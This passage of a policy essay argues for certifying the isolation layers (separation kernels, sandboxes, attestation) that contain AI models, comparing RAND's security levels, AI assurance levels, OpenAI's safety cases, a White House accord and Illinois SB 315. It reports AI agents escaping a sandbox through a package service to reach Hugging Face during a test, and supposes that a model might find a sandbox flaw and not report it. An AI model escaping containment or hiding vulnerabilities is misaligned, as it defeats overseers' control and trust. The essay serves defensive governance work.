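| Public requirements document | A profile for servers that run model-written code, and perhaps another for machines that hold weights | A standards body such as NIST, with AI companies and cloud providers | Companies keep their designs secret and change them often |
| Stated threat and assumptions | A hostile program of a given hacking ability, and a list of what the operator must guarantee | The company, with a laboratory checking the list | Nobody knows the abilities of the next model |
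| Formal policy | A complete list of permitted flows between sandboxes, filters, weights and networks, with a proof that the isolation software enforces it | Infrastructure engineers and proof specialists | Flow rules cannot express whether a permitted request is harmful |
| Hardware inside the scope | Approved types of processor, accelerator and network card, with tests of the features that keep jobs apart | Chip makers and cloud providers | Many suppliers, closed firmware and frequent updates |
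| Independent laboratory | Evaluators who can read the source code and attack a copy of the system | Common Criteria laboratories together with AI security firms | Few qualified people, and no established accreditation |
| Government penetration testing | Officials who try to break out of the sandbox with the help of strong models | The NSA or a national AI security institute | Staff, legal authority and access |
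| Maintenance duties | New tests after important changes to the infrastructure, and whenever a more capable model arrives | The company and its laboratory | Engineers may change the system every day |

Companies could adopt the list of threats and assumptions immediately, because it needs no new technology. In the four-partition design described earlier, the threat would be a hostile program that controls the whole Linux guest. The assumptions would include that the network card's firmware is genuine and that no approved service lets a program upload files to a stranger's account. Each assumption needs a person responsible for checking it. Anthropic wrongly believed that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access, and a person assigned to check that assumption would at least have had a reason to test the connection.

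A formal policy is also partly feasible. The rule that a Linux guest may write only to the filter has an exact meaning, and a proof about it does not depend on how capable the guest's software is. A harmful request has no comparably exact definition, so the filter's rules would remain a matter of judgement.

AI still lacks a body to decide which laboratories are competent to evaluate it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that had passed the legislature by 9 September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane would prefer federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. NIAP does much the same job for Common Criteria laboratories.

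An evaluator's systems can fail too, as the errors in Irregular's test set-ups at Anthropic and Meta showed. Any laboratory that tests a dangerous model should therefore have its own isolation checked first.

### Accelerators from many suppliers

The 2008 evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B covered one card with one processor. An AI data centre contains thousands of accelerators and network cards with their own firmware, and a large company buys them from several suppliers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that OpenAI made deals in October 2025 to add chips from Broadcom and AMD. Each design has its own security architecture.

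Evaluators could apply the SKPP's platform assurance to these parts. But if a company used five types of accelerator and each received three firmware updates a year, evaluating every update would require fifteen new evaluations a year. BSI certified PikeOS on two small NXP processors almost a year after it certified the same kernel.

Attestation could take over part of this work. The chip signs a statement that identifies the software it has loaded, and a remote computer compares the statement with a list of approved versions. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential computing for AI models includes attestation and hardware isolation among the guarantees for a service provider to offer. BSI already publishes checksums for PikeOS's files. With attestation, an auditor could check every few minutes that thousands of machines were running the evaluated files.

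However, attestation only identifies software, which may still contain flaws. An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the chip's firmware and secret key. Some accelerators lack the necessary features. According to elsiejang1, Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

An evaluation could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving accelerators out at first. Model-written code usually runs on ordinary processors, so the evaluated product could be a server that runs this code and connects to the model over a network. This would not protect the model's weights, but it would cover the kind of sandbox from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

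### Government testers

The NSA's attack on INTEGRITY-178B was the main independent test of that kernel. The nearest counterpart in US AI policy is a June 2026 executive order. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order calls for a month of government access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

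This arrangement gives officials access to the model, but not necessarily to the machines around it. It also comes too late to test containment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so preventing such an escape requires attacking the sandbox before the test begins.

The number of customers would be manageable, since only a few companies train the most capable models. Finding testers would be harder, because they would need to understand both operating systems and AI, and the companies they examined could probably pay them more.

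Models can do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. These attacks can continue day and night, which no government team could match. But OpenAI designs the attacks and reports the results, so they are more like Green Hills' own tests than the NSA's. A model might also find a vulnerability and not report it, especially if the sandbox was built to hold that model.

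Government testers could reduce both problems by using another company's model to attack the system. They could also publish how long they spent and which models they used, without revealing any weakness they found. NIAP's report on INTEGRITY-178B gave no such details.

### Security levels for model weights

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and gives a preliminary example of a security system that would roughly achieve each. Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains the method in a summary with the same title.

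This scale resembles the Common Criteria's grades of attack potential, because each level stands for resistance to a certain class of attacker. The recommendations include technical isolation; SecurityWeek reported, for example, that RAND favours confidential computing. But a company that installs confidential computing still has to provide evidence that it has configured it correctly and that nobody can bypass it.

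*SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops the top level into a standard. The threat it addresses is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. This is at least as demanding as the threat assumed for high robustness. The standard calls for data centre requirements that are specific to AI, let researchers stay productive and can be updated, and the SKPP met none of those conditions.

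A later report by RAND extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Unlike weights, which a company can keep in one place, these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a separation kernel could do little to contain them. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so an auditor could use it to describe a company's protection but not to pass or fail the company.

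RAND's levels mainly address break-ins by thieves, whereas the incidents of 2026 involved models getting out. Some measures, such as limiting the traffic that may leave a cluster, help with both problems. But encrypting the weights in memory, which helps against theft, would not have stopped agents from reaching Hugging Face through a package service.

### Assurance levels and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes the closest AI counterpart to EALs, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-2, auditors spend months on an assessment. They receive partial access to the inner workings of important systems, samples of training logs, and records of how the company allocates computing power. They may also remove safeguards to examine them. At AAL-4, auditors continuously verify the company's claims and look for active attempts to deceive them. This requires a full understanding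 of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance.

The Common Criteria grade the evidence about a product, whereas these levels depend heavily on the auditors' access and time. The second approach suits a company whose systems change every week, but auditors could spend months there without checking its isolation software against an exact policy unless someone tells them to.

OpenAI comes closer to asking for evidence about isolation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument about risk supported by evidence.

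The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes recommendations that developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeter, using versions of the model saved during training. They should also attack every service the model could access, such as an internet cache. A package service like the one in the July incident would be an obvious target. The recommendations also include keeping transcripts of the agents' activity in storage where nobody can alter them afterwards.

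These attacks would produce evidence that a particular boundary had held against a particular model. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. The review is also internal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers review the safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The veto gives them serious power, but they all answer to the same chief executive, so their review is no substitute for one by BSI or the NSA.

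### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, the companies should also make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

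The last point is a goal for containment, but the accord does not specify what evidence would show that a company had met it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who examine quite different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so a common method could still follow. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, which makes a government scheme like NIAP's unlikely for now.

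Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

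The developer writes its own framework, just as SYSGO wrote its own security target. The Act lists ten topics for the framework to cover. The topics closest to isolation are the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The Act does not specify how strong a sandbox should be or which tests an auditor should run, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework faithfully even if the framework was weak.

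The audit provisions also do not create a government body to accredit auditors or confirm their findings. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The Act leaves room for something stricter, because a framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards. If a standard for isolating AI workloads existed, large developers would have to explain their approach to it publicly, and auditors could compare that explanation with the machines.

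*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) applies a useful test to assurance frameworks. A framework gets credit for assigning an organisation a task only if it also supplies the template, schema or other material for doing it. Neither the accord nor the Illinois Act would get any credit on isolation under this test.

| Proposal or rule | Legal force | Isolation evidence or process |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | None | Recommends technical measures, including isolation |
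| SL5 standard | None | Sets technical requirements for data centres |
| AI Assurance Levels | None | Mainly process and access, with hardware included at the top level |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | None | Evidence from repeated attacks on sandboxes and networks, reviewed internally |
| White House accord | None | Process, plus a goal that models should not hack other systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Process only |

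Management standards have the same weakness, because a company could follow one carefully and still run a badly isolated server. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on one such standard, ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

### A layer that does not depend on the model

The best argument for certifying the isolation layer is that it can change more slowly than the models. In Rushby's design, the kernel's task stays the same whichever program runs above it. Suppose an evaluation takes a year and a company replaces its best model every three months. By the time an evaluation of one model ended, the company would have released four newer ones. An evaluation of the isolation layer, if valid for five years, could serve twenty models.

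OpenAI's experience in August 2026 casts some doubt on this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened its networks and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Many workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them, and the changes caused significant costs and delays.

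The layer needed so much rebuilding within weeks that it is hardly stable, but many of the changes concerned services, privileges and network routes, which would sit above a certified kernel. The mechanism that separates two virtual machines can change much less often, so if companies certify anything for five years, it should be this mechanism rather than the whole platform.

The evidence that a kernel is secure can go out of date even if the kernel doesn't change, because attackers improve. If a model can cheaply supply the expertise that counts towards attack potential, an attack that seemed out of reach when atsec tested PikeOS in 2021 may now be practical. The evidence therefore depends on what the model can do, even if the kernel's task does not. A certificate for AI infrastructure should require a new vulnerability analysis whenever the company introduces a model that is much better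 at hacking, as well as after a fixed number of years.

### Objections and replies

The SKPP took four years to write. At that pace, a profile begun at the end of 2026 would be ready at the end of 2030, almost three years after the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. A new team could work faster, because the requirements for start-up, configuration and mass-produced hardware that had to be invented for the SKPP are now public. It could also limit itself to one design, such as a server that runs hostile code and has no accelerators.

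The certMILS project had similar advantages, yet no government appears to have adopted its profile. AI companies may have a stronger motive to agree. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals. However, its proposed first threshold concerns whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour, not whether they can contain the model.

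Another objection is that a certificate covers one exact version, which poorly suits a system that engineers change every day. Even for ordinary products, Patel lists configuration drift after certification as a recurring failure. Collecting evidence automatically could help. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) extends OSCAL, NIST's format for security controls, with sixteen properties for AI. These record what to measure, when and how to measure it, and why the threshold is defensible, so that software can run the check. For a sandbox, one record might specify that no paths to the internet are allowed, and a program could block a test from starting if it found one.

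*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* likewise treats continuous evidence and automated checks as the benchmark for AI assurance, and ranks reliance on static documents such as PDF forms near the bottom of its scale. But a program can only repeat checks that somebody has already thought of, so it cannot replace evaluators who read the source code and imagine new attacks. People should re-examine the small core when it changes, while automated checks cover the configuration above it.

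A label can also imply more than the evidence supports, as the dispute over "EAL6+" showed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers one remedy, a four-level scale whose lowest rating means that the assessor did not have enough access. If any stage of the system's life receives that rating, so does the whole system. A company that refused to let assessors see its firmware could not use good results elsewhere to hide the gap. The rule would be harsh for a component like PikeOS, whose evaluation deliberately excluded the hardware, but it is reasonable for a complete AI system.

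The most serious objection is that assumptions pass the risk to the integrator. An AI company may develop, integrate and operate its own infrastructure, in which case the risk stays inside the company but nobody outside may notice a false assumption. The most promising reply is to certify only the small core and require a safety case for the system around it. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that such a case argues for a system's safety in one particular setting, which a kernel's certificate cannot do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases in the same way. The certificate would then support one claim in the argument, and the company would have to support the others:

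| Claim about the four-partition design | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The kernel permits only the configured flows | Certificate or proof |
| The configuration contains only the intended flows | An automatic list of every path to the network, read by a second person |
| The filter blocks requests that break its rules | A separate evaluation, with attacks by strong models |
| The machine runs the approved firmware and kernel | Attestation |
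| Timing channels are too slow to reveal the secrets on the machine | Measured rates, with valuable keys kept on another computer |

A safety case also helps a company decide where to spend its effort. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in the kernel, 95% in the configuration and 90% in the filter, and treats these three claims as independent. The chance that all three hold is

```
0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85
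```

Raising confidence in the kernel to 99.9% leaves overall confidence at about 85%, while raising confidence in the filter to 97% increases it to 91%. These percentages are invented, but a company with a weak filter would gain little from a better kernel certificate.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That is a good reason to doubt any argument about how a model will behave, but it applies less to the claim that a Linux guest cannot write to the filter's memory. Engineers can test and prove that claim much as they did for separation kernels. Regulators could therefore demand stronger evidence for this part of a safety case than anyone can yet provide for the model itself.
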